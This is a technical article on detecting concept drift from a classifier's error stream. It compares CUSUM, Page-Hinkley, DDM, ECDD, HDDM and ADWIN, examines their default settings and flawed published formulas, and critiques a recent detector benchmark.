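An e-detector for an error rate of at most 10% is not designed to detect a rise from 5% to 9%. The method in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) needs no such limit. It computes a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic against every possible constant error rate and uses the smallest value, so the chart raises an alarm only when no constant error rate fits the whole stream.

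For a shift in the mean of normal data with a known standard deviation, the first-order delay is the same as when the user knows both means, provided enough observations precede the change to estimate the baseline mean. If the change comes after only a handful of observations, the stream is almost indistinguishable from one that had the new mean all along. The statistic also has a separate term for every starting time, so in this form the work per observation grows with the length of the stream.

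Saha and Ramdas also consider the stricter requirement that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The gambler must then split a single unit among all possible starting times, so later bets start with smaller stakes. As a result, a change at time T takes roughly log(T)/KL more observations to detect. On the error stream, if the error rate rises to 15% at the 100,000th prediction, detection takes about 940 more predictions, plus smaller terms.

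### Conformal martingales

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed *conformal test martingales*, which apply the betting idea to ranks. The chart gives each new observation a p-value, which is the share of observations so far, including the new one, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing changes, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. A bet that multiplies the balance by f(p) is therefore fair if f averages 1 over that range. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use f(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85), which is 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 0.27 when p is 0.5.

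The method also works for images or text if the user first reduces each item to a single score, such as its distance from the nearest earlier example. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using the balance to decide when to retrain a model. In one of its tests, the balance began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a package, nonconform, with three ready-made versions of the method.

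A single running balance shrinks before a change occurs, which makes the change slower to detect. In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the delay is at least about 9% of the baseline's length, so a change at the millionth observation goes undetected for at least about 90,000 more. Restarting the bet at every observation solves this. In their simulations of a 1.2σ shift, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm held at 5%, the restarted version had a median delay up to about 350 times shorter.

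Vovk's CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions compare the current balance with its earlier values, but they too can be slow when the balance is an average over several bets. After a long baseline, the average consists mostly of whichever bet lost least on unchanged data, which may be the wrong bet for detecting the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can then grow with the square root of the required ARL0 instead of its logarithm. Running the recursion Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) separately for each bet and averaging the totals fixes this. In simulations with five bets and an ARL0 of at least 10,000, this method was faster than Vovk's versions, and the gap was wider when the change came later. The simulations compare only conformal methods, so they do not measure the delay relative to a calibrated CUSUM.

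Like a self-starting chart, any method that ranks new data against old eventually absorbs a change into its baseline. Suppose a very large upward shift follows 100 baseline observations. The first shifted observation is the largest so far and has a p-value below 0.01. After 100 shifted observations, the next p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and after 900 anywhere between 0 and 0.9, which is hard to distinguish from an unchanged stream. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a version with learned scores achieves the optimal delay, log(ARL0)/KL, but because of this absorption the result applies only to changes that come after a long baseline.

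## Building drift detectors from a model's errors

Detectors that monitor a classifier's errors all run the same loop. The classifier predicts a label, the true label arrives, and the detector records a 1 for an error or a 0 for a correct prediction. It then updates its statistic and compares it with a limit. After an alarm, the user usually retrains the model on recent data and restarts the detector. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) points out that this loop assumes each true label arrives before the next prediction.

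*Dealing with Change*, a book chapter on the MOA software for data streams, separates *real* change, where the probability of a label given the input changes, from *virtual* change, where only the inputs do. A model's error stream does not distinguish the two, and real change can leave the error rate unchanged. Suppose a spam filter wrongly blocks 5% of all messages and wrongly admits another 5%. If spammers change tactics so that it wrongly admits 9% and wrongly blocks 1%, its error rate is still 10%. Separate charts for the two kinds of mistake would detect this change.

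A change that affects few inputs also barely raises the overall error rate. If the error rate rises from 10% to 50% on one input in twenty, the overall rate rises only to 12%. The sum in the CUSUM designed earlier for a rise to 15% tends to fall at any error rate below 12.4%, so the chart would probably miss this change for a long time.

Virtual change, however, can raise an alarm if the new inputs are harder for the model. *What Changed?* (2026) ran several error-based detectors on a stream in which only the inputs changed. The detectors raised alarms even with thresholds that had given no false alarms on unchanged streams. Retraining was the wrong response because the rule that assigned the labels had not changed.

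### Page-Hinkley is a CUSUM with an estimated mean

The Page-Hinkley test, one of the most common drift detectors, keeps a running total of deviations from the average of the stream so far:

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + xₙ − x̄ₙ − k.

Here xₙ is the newest observation, x̄ₙ is the average of x₁ through xₙ, and k is a small tolerance. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds its past minimum by more than a threshold h. Most software calls k "delta" and h "lambda" or "threshold". *NOMAD* (2025) uses the test in this form on the forecast errors of time-series models to decide when to update them.

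The difference between the total and its minimum is Page's CUSUM. If the newest observation takes the total to a new minimum, the difference is zero. Otherwise the minimum stays where it was, and the difference changes by xₙ − x̄ₙ − k. The difference therefore follows

Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + xₙ − x̄ₙ − k),

which is the upward chart with the running average in place of a known baseline mean. Suppose a classifier has made 10 mistakes in 100 predictions, and the running total is −0.600, its lowest value so far. With k = 0.005, the next four predictions give:

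| Prediction | Average error rate | Running total | Minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (correct) | 0.099 | −0.704 | −0.704 | 0 |
| 102 (wrong) | 0.108 | 0.183 | −0.704 | 0.887 |
| 103 (correct) | 0.107 | 0.071 | −0.704 | 0.775 |
| 104 (wrong) | 0.115 | 0.951 | −0.704 | 1.655 |

Many versions also multiply the old sum by a *forgetting factor* α just below 1 before adding the new deviation. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that α = 1 gives the classical test and that a smaller α puts more weight on recent deviations. When α is below 1, the running-total and reset-at-zero forms no longer give identical results.

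Published CUSUM formulas can also omit the baseline. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) gives the increment as xₙ − k, where xₙ is the observed value. This works only if xₙ is already a deviation from the baseline. On a raw error stream with an error rate of 10%, k = 0.005 and h = 50, the sum would rise by an average of 0.095 per prediction and raise a false alarm about every 530 predictions.

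### What the default settings do

The documentation for *PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a Python library built on MOA, gives defaults of k = 0.005, h = 50, α = 0.9999 and a minimum of 30 observations before the first possible alarm. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley* lists the same four values. Menelaus, another Python library, has defaults of k = 0.01 and h = 20.

On an error stream, the threshold h is roughly a count of excess mistakes. *The Blind Spot Paradox* gives the approximate delay after a rise of Δ in the error rate as h/(Δ − k), if the reference error rate is fixed. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the CapyMOA defaults (h = 50, k = 0.005) give 50/0.045, or about 1,110 predictions, in which the model makes about 56 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate. The forgetting factor adds about 70 predictions to the delay, because it shrinks the sum by 0.01% at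 every step. At a sum of 50, that loss is 0.005 per prediction, as large as k itself. A rise of less than one percentage point therefore doesn't tend to bring the sum to the threshold, however long it lasts.

The table gives the delay and the ARL0 for three settings, assuming a known baseline error rate of 10%. The middle row uses the settings from *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting drift without labels. *STUDD* applied Page-Hinkley to the error rate, with k reduced to 0.001 and the other parameters at their defaults.

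| k | h | α | Delay, 10% to 15% | ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 0.9999 | 1,180 | about 3 million |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.9999 | 1,080 | about 170,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 500 | about 33,000 |

Two users who report running Page-Hinkley with default settings can therefore have false alarm rates that differ by a factor of 90. Rare false alarms also explain only part of the long delay in the first row. A CUSUM designed for this rise, with k set for an error rate halfway between the rates before and after it and an ARL0 of 3 million, detects it in about 770 predictions.

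**The running mean.** These delays assume a fixed reference, but Page-Hinkley's running average absorbs part of the shift, as a self-starting chart does. How much this matters depends on how many predictions the detector has seen since its last restart. With the CapyMOA defaults and a rise from 10% to 15%, a sum that starts at zero and follows its average path behaves as follows:

| Predictions before the rise | Predictions from the rise to the alarm |
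|---|---|
| 1,000 | No alarm: the sum peaks at about 47 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 5,000 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,270 |

Chance shifts individual alarms by several hundred predictions in either direction. With 1,000 earlier predictions, the average chart will not cross the threshold, and its sum starts to shrink about 4,000 predictions after the rise, but some individual charts will still cross it.

A model that is still learning makes this worse. Suppose a retrained classifier is wrong on 30% of its first 500 predictions and on 10% of the next 1,500. The running average is then 15%. If the error rate later rises to 15%, the detector measures no excess, and its sum tends to fall. Leaving the learning period out of the average, or fixing the reference once the error rate has settled, avoids this problem.

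The defaults, h = 50 and k = 0.005, are in the units of the data, not in standard deviations. On the sound sensor, h is 50 decibels, or 25σ, and k is only 0.0025σ. An upward chart with these settings gives a false alarm about every 730 readings, or twice a day. If an error stream codes a mistake as 100 instead of 1, a single mistake raises an alarm.

Such a false alarm is easy to miss, as the example in CapyMOA's documentation shows. The stream consists of random 0s and 1s up to index 998 and random whole numbers from 4 to 7 after that. The detector raises alarms at indices 1014 and 1685. The distribution doesn't change after index 999, so the second alarm is false.

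MOA's chapter recommends setting k to half the expected change, in standard deviations, and gives 3 to 5 as typical values for h. Those values of h suit a shift of about 1σ. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% is only 0.17σ, and with k at half of that and h = 5, the chart gives a false alarm about every 50 predictions.

Standardising the data avoids the problem of units. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on predicting radio interference, averages its data in blocks of 100, standardises the averages, and applies a two-sided Page-Hinkley test with k = 0.3 and h = 10. It chose k and h using 20 recordings that contained no change and were not in the test data. If the block averages are independent and normal, Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm about every 2,200 blocks. On the error stream, the same settings would take about eight blocks, or 800 predictions,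 to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. The paper's own detector and the Page-Hinkley test gave nearly the same results, and the paper attributes most of its gains to how the system adapted after an alarm.

The direction of change a detector responds to is another setting to check. *The Blind Spot Paradox* notes that Page-Hinkley in River, a Python library for streaming data, is two-sided by default, so it raises an alarm when the error rate falls as well as when it rises. An improving model can therefore trigger its own retraining.

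### DDM compares the error rate with its best past value

João Gama and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It rests on the idea that a classifier that keeps learning from a stable stream should make fewer mistakes over time, or at least no more. After t predictions, DDM computes the overall error rate pₜ and its standard deviation sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It stores the lowest error rate so far, p_min, and the standard deviation at that point, s_min. It raises an alarm when

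pₜ + sₜ ≥ p_min + 3s_min,

and gives a warning when the multiplier is 2 instead of 3. Menelaus uses these multipliers by default and waits for 30 predictions.

DDM needs no guess about the size of the change, but pₜ averages over every prediction since the last alarm, so a long stable period dilutes new mistakes. MOA's chapter warns that this can make DDM slow. For a rise from 10% to 15%, with the lowest error rate equal to the true 10%, the approximate delays are:

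| Stable predictions before the rise | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 |

After a long stable period, DDM's detection delay grows with the square root of that period's length. DDM adds sₜ to the average error rate before comparing it with the limit, so the average must rise about two standard deviations above the old error rate to signal drift. That distance shrinks as 1/√t, but the average rises by only 0.05/t for each prediction after the change. The delay of a CUSUM with a fixed reference does not grow with the length of the stable period.

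The minimum of 30 predictions is too low for accurate models. If a model makes no mistakes in its first 30 predictions, p_min, s_min and the alarm limit are all zero, so the next mistake raises an alarm. This happens to 4% of new detectors at an error rate of 10%, to 21% at 5%, and to 74% at 1%. A user with an accurate model should raise the minimum to several times the average number of predictions between mistakes.

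*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a variant, RDDM, that discards old predictions and recalculates its statistics from recent ones. This shortens the delay in detecting drift after a long stable period, but it also removes part of the evidence for what the baseline was.

### ECDD compares a fast average with a slow one

DDM has no setting for the rate of false alarms. Ross and colleagues designed ECDD to have one. The detector keeps two estimates of the error rate. The fast one is an EWMA, Zₜ, with λ = 0.2. The slow one, p̂ₜ, is the plain average of all errors so far, and takes the place of the known baseline in an ordinary EWMA chart. For each prediction, ECDD carries out these steps:

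1. Record the error Xₜ as 1 or 0.
2. Update the slow average: p̂ₜ = p̂ₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁)/t.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the EWMA with the usual formula for an error stream, using p̂ₜ as the baseline error rate.
4. Look up the limit multiplier Lₜ for the current p̂ₜ and the required ARL0.
5. Update the fast average, and raise an alarm if Zₜ exceeds p̂ₜ by more than Lₜ of its standard deviations.

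Suppose both averages are 0.1 after 1,000 predictions, and the next three predictions are wrong. The fast average rises to 0.28, 0.424 and then 0.539, while the slow average rises only to 0.103. The formula for an ARL0 of 400 then gives a limit of 0.44, so the alarm comes at the third mistake.

The formulas for L in step 4 are seventh-degree polynomials in the error rate, so the detector does not have to repeat Ross and colleagues' simulations after every prediction. The versions in the preprint give these multipliers:

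| Error rate | L for ARL0 = 100 | L for ARL0 = 400 | L for ARL0 = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.45 | 3.65 | 1.55 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 3.36 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.57 | 2.95 | 2.54 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| 40% | −0.13 | 2.47 | 2.37 |

The values in each row should increase from left to right, but they do so only in the 30% row. Below an error rate of about 12%, the formula for 1,000 gives a lower limit than the one for 100. At 40%, the formula for 100 puts the limit below the estimated error rate, so the detector would raise an alarm every few predictions.

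With a known error rate of 10%, the three printed formulas give a false alarm about every 50, 250 and 40 predictions, respectively. An average of 1,000 predictions between false alarms (an ARL0 of 1,000) would require an L of about 4. At an error rate of 5%, the formula meant to give an ARL0 of 1,000 sets the limit at 0.16, so every mistake raises an alarm.

The missing square root in the preprint's listing makes matters worse. Without it, even the formula for an ARL0 of 400 gives a limit of 0.2 at an error rate of 10%, so almost every mistake triggers an alarm. The listing also updates the slow average as if one extra correct prediction came before the first real one, but this hardly matters after a few dozen predictions.

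These errors also appear in software. The Python drift detection library *Frouros* offers ECDD with a default ARL0 of 400, according to its *ECDDWTConfig*. An R port of its code, *Adapted EWMA for Concept Drift Detection (ECDD) method*, restores the square root but keeps the same formula for an ARL0 of 1,000. It also replaces one coefficient in the formula for 400 with the corresponding one from the formula for 1,000, which makes little difference at low error rates.

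A third mistake in the R port is much more serious. When the code updates the slow average, it stores only the correction, (Xₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁)/t, instead of adding it to the old average. The estimate then stays close to zero, and so does the limit after any correct prediction. On a stream with a steady error rate of 10%, the code raises a false alarm at the 31st prediction, the first one it tests, 96% of the time. It then restarts and does the same again.

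CapyMOA's *EWMAChart* lets the user set λ and the minimum number of predictions but not the ARL0, although being able to set the ARL0 distinguished ECDD from its rivals. Users of any version can estimate the ARL0 by simulating independent errors at the model's usual error rate.

### How well ECDD did in its own experiments

Ross and colleagues compared ECDD with *paired learners*, which compares a model trained on all the data with one trained only on a recent window, and with a detector based on Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Each detector monitored two classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and a nearest-neighbour method that gives each input the most common label among the three most similar past examples. After an alarm, the classifier restarted from scratch, except that paired learners could keep a few recent observations.

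The artificial streams had two classes whose labels swapped at observation 50 or 200, and the experiment repeated each stream 10,000 times. On the SINE stream, with the change at 200 and an ARL0 of 600, linear discriminant analysis had an accuracy of 0.52 without a detector and 0.90 with ECDD, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for the two competing methods. On GAUSS, where the classes overlap more, ECDD raised accuracy from 0.52 to 0.71, and the competing methods gave 0.71 and 0.72.

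When the change came at observation 50, an ARL0 of 100 gave higher accuracy than an ARL0 of 600 (0.63 against 0.59 on GAUSS). There was little time for false alarms before the change, so faster detection mattered more. When the change came at observation 200, the two settings had almost the same accuracy.

These streams provide little evidence about how well charts detect small shifts. Swapping the labels raises a classifier's error rate from 10% to 90%, a jump of 2.7σ, which almost any chart detects within a few predictions. Ross and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, found nearly equal accuracies and chose 0.2. The choice of λ matters far more for a rise from 10% to 15%, as the comparison with λ = 0.01 showed.

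ECDD was less accurate than paired learners when change was gradual. In a further test, the share of swapped labels rose steadily from none to all over 100 observations. With the nearest-neighbour classifier on SINE, paired learners reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for ECDD and 0.80 for the sequential test. However, paired learners need much more computation for most classifiers.

The best-known result comes from 45,312 half-hourly observations of the New South Wales electricity market between May 1996 and December 1998. The classifiers use electricity demand in two Australian states to predict whether the price is above its average over the past 24 hours. ECDD raised the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis from 0.70 to 0.86 and of nearest-neighbour classification from 0.73 to 0.88. Both rival methods reached the same accuracies, but with their best settings, which Ross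 and colleagues found by trying many on the same data.

ECDD was most accurate with an ARL0 of 100, about two days of data, and only one percentage point less accurate with an ARL0 of 1,000. Ross and colleagues took the success of the low ARL0 as a sign of frequent changes, but persistence in the labels could explain it equally well. A price above its daily average tends to stay there for several hours, so neighbouring labels are often the same. With frequent restarts, a model learns from the latest few labels and can benefit from this persistence even if its alarms are false. We cannot distinguish between the two explanations from the accuracy figures, because nobody knows when, or whether, the market changed.

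The case for ECDD therefore rests on control over false alarms rather than on higher accuracy. Ross and colleagues showed why that control matters with paired learners, whose settings gave an ARL0 of 600 on SINE but only 285 on GAUSS with the same classifier. ECDD's formulas depend only on the error rate, so they should carry over between streams, but the three printed formulas do not produce their stated ARL0 values. The table also has no formula for an ARL0 of 600, which half of the main experiments used, so those experiments must have relied on something not in the table.

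### HDDM replaces the standard deviation with a guaranteed bound

DDM and ECDD both rely on an estimated standard deviation. The HDDM detectors use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. For n such values, the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). To keep that chance below c, the margin has to be

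ε = √(ln(1/c)/(2n)).

HDDM-A uses plain averages. It records the point at which the error rate plus its margin was lowest, and tests whether the average error since then is significantly higher. The documentation for scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A* gives a default c of 0.001 for an alarm.

HDDM-W does the same with EWMAs, which react faster to sudden changes. It uses a related inequality for unequally weighted averages, which replaces 1/n in the margin with the sum of the squared weights. For an EWMA that has run for a while, this sum is λ/(2 − λ), the same factor as in the ordinary EWMA limits. With λ = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the margin is √(0.0256 × 6.91/2), or about 0.30.

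If the baseline error rate is known to be 10%, HDDM-W raises an alarm only when the recent error rate reaches about 40%, a margin of about 30 percentage points. An ordinary EWMA chart with the same λ has a standard deviation of 0.048, so this margin corresponds to an L of more than 6, about twice the usual value. Reducing the margin to five percentage points requires a λ of about 0.0015, which is equivalent to averaging nearly 1,400 predictions.

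The margin is wide because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including the errors of a model that is wrong half the time, which have a variance of 0.25. At an error rate of 10%, the variance is 0.09. According to MOA's chapter, the result is a low false alarm rate and a long delay compared with other tests.

The 0.001 is the false alarm rate of a single test, not of a whole stream, and the detector runs a test after every prediction. With a known baseline, the chance of a false alarm within n predictions is at most 0.001n, which guarantees only that the ARL0 is at least about 500. The actual ARL0 at an error rate of 10% is far higher, but the user cannot tell from the setting how much higher.

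*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes FHDDM, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to compare the error rate in a fixed-length window of recent predictions with the lowest window error rate so far. With a window of 100 predictions and c = 0.001, it signals drift when the error rate rises 19 percentage points above that minimum. The user again chooses which size of shift to detect, this time by setting the window length.

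### ADWIN keeps a window and cuts it

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids a fixed window length. It keeps a window of recent errors that grows as long as the stream looks stable. For each new error, it splits the window at many points into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If they differ by more than a margin, it discards data from the old end and reports a change. Hoeffding's inequality again supplies the margin,

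ε = √(ln(4W/c)/(2n)), with 1/n = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, W is their sum and c is a confidence setting. CapyMOA's *ADWIN Drift Detector* sets c to 0.002 by default.

Suppose the older 200 predictions have an error rate of 10% and the newer 200 have one of 30%. The difference of 0.20 is smaller than the margin of 0.26, so ADWIN does not cut the window at this split. With 400 predictions in each part and the same error rates, the margin falls to 0.19, and ADWIN cuts the window.

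ADWIN groups old errors into buckets that get larger with age, and tests only the boundaries between buckets. Its memory and computation grow with the logarithm of the window's length, whereas those of a CUSUM stay constant. But the user does not have to choose a size of shift to detect, and the average of the remaining window estimates the current error rate. After detecting a change, ADWIN drops the old data, so this average mostly reflects the new error rate, unlike the running mean in Page-Hinkley.

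Testing so many splits requires a wide margin. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15% after 10,000 predictions, the average difference takes about 5,250 more predictions to reach the margin above. A test that uses the actual variance of the errors needs only about 1,000. MOA's chapter likewise suggests that other tests may detect changes sooner at the same false alarm rate.

Software often runs these tests only at intervals to save time. *The Blind Spot Paradox* notes that River's ADWIN checks every 32 observations by default, so even a huge shift can go unreported for 31 observations. In CapyMOA's documentation example, the stream changes at index 999 and ADWIN raises alarms at indices 1023 and 1055, 32 observations apart. A single change can cause both alarms. MOA's chapter explains that ADWIN works slightly better if it drops at most one bucket per observation, so removing the data from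 before a change can take several cuts and trigger several alarms.

Some models have such detectors built in. An adaptive random forest, which combines many decision trees, gives each tree its own ADWIN and replaces the tree when that detector confirms a change. This helps the forest's accuracy but can prevent a second detector that monitors the forest's overall errors from signaling the drift. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15% and the forest recovers after 500 predictions, the Page-Hinkley sum reaches only about 22, below the alarm threshold of 50. A user who also wants to know that something changed should log the tree replacements.

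## How the drift detectors compare in tests

To compare drift detectors fairly, a tester has to know exactly when the data changed. Real streams rarely include that information, and artificial streams are often unrealistic. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore injected known changes into seven real datasets for their 2026 benchmark of 14 detectors. The datasets have between 8,563 and 100,000 observations and include electricity prices, forest cover types and gas sensor readings.

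Each trial begins by shuffling the dataset, which scatters any changes it already contains. The procedure then picks a random moment between 50% and 80% of the way through and alters the later observations in one of four ways:

- **Class prior:** it drops some of the observations of one class.
- **Label swap:** it relabels every observation of one class as another class.
- **Feature permutation:** it rearranges the input columns, so that a temperature might appear where the model expects a pressure.
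- **Feature filtering:** it drops every observation in which one chosen input is above its median.

An abrupt change affects every observation from the moment it occurs. In a gradual change, the chance that an observation is altered rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 observations. Each combination of dataset and change has 50 trials. A Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, predicts each label and then learns from it. Most of the detectors monitor the tree's errors.

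Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings by trying 30 random combinations on six of the datasets, then tested the best combination on the seventh. Earlier researchers often tuned a detector on the same data they used to judge it.

### How the benchmark scores alarms

An alarm is correct if it falls inside a *detection window*, which opens when the change begins and closes 500 to 2,500 observations after the change is complete, depending on the dataset. Any other alarm is false. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of changes detected. The main score, F1, combines them:

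F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that raises one correct and one false alarm in a trial has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With four false alarms instead of one, its F1 falls to 0.33.

Because each trial contains only one change, false alarms lower F1 sharply. In the two largest datasets, about 65,000 observations come before the change on average. A chart with an ARL0 of 10,000 gives six or seven false alarms in that time, so its F1 is about 0.25 even if it detects every change. Tuning for F1 therefore favours very high thresholds.

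The benchmark counts every alarm inside a window as correct, so repeat alarms raise precision. In a tutorial for CapyMOA, whose scoring code follows the benchmark, ADWIN raises two alarms for one change and both count as correct. Iovine and colleagues count a repeat alarm as neither correct nor false, which seems fairer.

### Results

The table gives averages over the four kinds of change for the leaders and the chart-based detectors. Rank 1 is the best of 14.

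| Detector | Rank, abrupt | Rank, gradual | F1, abrupt | Recall, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| STEPD | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| HDDM-W | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| GMA | 8.2 | 5.3 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| CUSUM | 8.2 | 8.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| DDM | 8.7 | 7.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| EWMA | 10.7 | 11.7 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Page-Hinkley | 11.9 | 11.0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

SEED works much like ADWIN. It stores errors in blocks, tests for a change at the boundaries between blocks, and merges neighbouring blocks with similar error rates so it has fewer boundaries to test.

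STEPD compares the error rate over the last W predictions with the rate over all earlier ones since the last alarm, using a standard test for the difference between two proportions. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of 10,000 earlier predictions and on 20% of the last 100. The difference, after a small continuity correction, is 0.095 and its standard error is 0.030, so the test statistic is 3.1, which is enough for an alarm at STEPD's usual significance level of 0.003. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute much of STEPD's success to tuning, which did not improve SEED over its default settings.

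Even the best detectors missed nearly half of the abrupt changes, partly because two of the four kinds of change do not necessarily raise the error rate. If the procedure drops observations from the class that the tree finds hardest, the tree makes fewer mistakes, but the benchmark still counts the lack of an alarm as a miss. No detector had an F1 above 0.31 on class prior or feature filtering changes.

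### GMA's rank comes from constant alarms

GMA and EWMA both average recent errors, giving older ones less weight, yet GMA ranks much higher. Cerqueira and colleagues trace GMA to Roberts's original chart. Their EWMA is ECDD, since the documentation for CapyMOA's *EWMAChart* cites Ross and colleagues. The gap in rank seems to come from how each detector implements the same principle.

GMA detected nearly every change because it raised alarms all the time, as Cerqueira and colleagues note in their appendix. Its precision is only 0.05 to 0.08. Averaged over the seven datasets, an alarm at a random moment would fall inside the window 5.5% of the time for abrupt changes and 11% for gradual ones.

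The benchmark's scoring favors frequent alarms. On gradual label swaps, a detector that raised an alarm at every observation would have an F1 of about 0.19, higher than 11 of the 14 detectors tested.

The search for settings probably pushed GMA toward constant alarms. According to the documentation of CapyMOA's *GeometricMovingAverage*, the user sets a fixed threshold, 1.0 by default. On an error stream, the detector averages deviations between −1 and 1, so the average can never exceed 1.0 and the default detector never raises an alarm. With the default smoothing and an error rate of 10%, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The search included thresholds of 0.01, which gives almost constant alarms, and 0.1, which is nearly five standard deviations, but nothing in between. A detector that never raises an alarm scores zero, while constant alarms score about 0.10 on abrupt changes,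 so the search would favor constant alarms.

### Are Page-Hinkley and EWMA fundamentally limited?

Cerqueira and colleagues found that Page-Hinkley and EWMA did badly with both default and tuned settings. They suggest that the two methods have fundamental limitations, but the evidence for this is weak.

Page-Hinkley is a CUSUM with an estimated mean and a forgetting factor α, so a fundamental flaw should affect both about equally. But on abrupt changes, CUSUM ranks 8.2 and Page-Hinkley 11.9. The forgetting factor can explain much of the gap. The search covered values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. Each prediction adds at most 1 to the sum, so the sum can never exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2, 5 and 10 for the first three values. All the thresholds were 30 or more, so the detector can never signal with those three values.

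If the error rate rises by 30 percentage points, the average sum reaches the threshold in only 5 of the 42 combinations of α and threshold. These combinations do not include CapyMOA's default α, 0.9999.

Poor tuning does not explain why the default settings also failed, but Page-Hinkley did better in other tests. Iovine and colleagues ran ten CapyMOA detectors with default settings on 16 datasets. Page-Hinkley was slow but gave few false alarms, and its overall score was competitive. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Page-Hinkley with a threshold of 15 detected 932 of 1,080 changes in the errors of a Hoeffding tree. The changes in those streams were easier to detect because the tree made no errors beforehand.

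Cerqueira and colleagues' results also vary with the classifier. On the electricity data with swapped labels, Page-Hinkley had an F1 of 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, which combines many classifiers. The score of 0.78 tied for second place, behind SEED at 0.82. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the detectors rank largely the same with all five classifiers, but this was not true of Page-Hinkley.

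EWMA scored zero with all five classifiers, so its problem is more basic. The search could not adjust EWMA's limit directly because CapyMOA's version has no setting for it. Ross and colleagues fitted their published formulas for the limit at λ = 0.2, a value the search did not include. If CapyMOA uses the formula for an ARL0 of 400, at λ = 0.9 and an error rate of 10% the limit is 1.01, which an average of 0s and 1s cannot reach. At an error rate of 60%, which is possible in datasets with eight or ten classes, the limit is about 2 even with λ = 0.2.

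These calculations do not fully explain the zeros, but they suggest that the calibration of the limit is part of the cause. This benchmark did not include an EWMA chart whose limit suits its λ and baseline.

### Classifiers that keep learning

A more serious problem for charts is that the classifier in these tests learns from every label, so the rise in its error rate does not last. *The Blind Spot Paradox* measures this with an adaptive random forest on simulated streams where the forest's error rate jumps by 33 percentage points. A CUSUM with a threshold of 50 detected none of 100 changes. When the experimenters stopped the forest from replacing its trees, the CUSUM detected 49. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors.

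Larger changes can be harder to detect because the forest recovers from them faster. The sum's peak averaged about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, but only 19 for a jump of 50 points. With the threshold lowered to 25, the CUSUM detected 92% of jumps of about 33 points and 4% of jumps of 50 points.

The benchmark's electricity test has the same pattern. With an adaptive random forest, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley both had an F1 of 0, while STEPD had 0.57 and HDDM-W 0.62. STEPD and HDDM-W compare recent errors with earlier ones, so a short burst of errors can trigger them.

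A CUSUM can also catch a short burst if its threshold is low enough. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 40% for 100 predictions and then returns to normal. The burst adds about 30 extra mistakes, too few to bring the sum to 50, the lowest CUSUM threshold in the benchmark's search. The CUSUM designed earlier for a rise to 15% has a threshold of 10 and gives a false alarm about every 10,000 predictions. It would detect the burst after about 36 predictions.

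### What the benchmark leaves out

Shuffling makes neighbouring observations independent, but errors in a real stream often come in bursts, which can cut a chart's ARL0 to a fraction of its intended value. A detector that raises few false alarms on shuffled data may therefore raise many on the same data in their original order.

The benchmark also supplies every label immediately after the prediction. If labels arrived a week late, every detector would signal drift at least a week later, and the model would take longer to relearn.

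Each trial has a single change, which comes after at least 4,000 observations. The results are therefore little evidence of how a detector performs soon after a restart, or when changes come close together.

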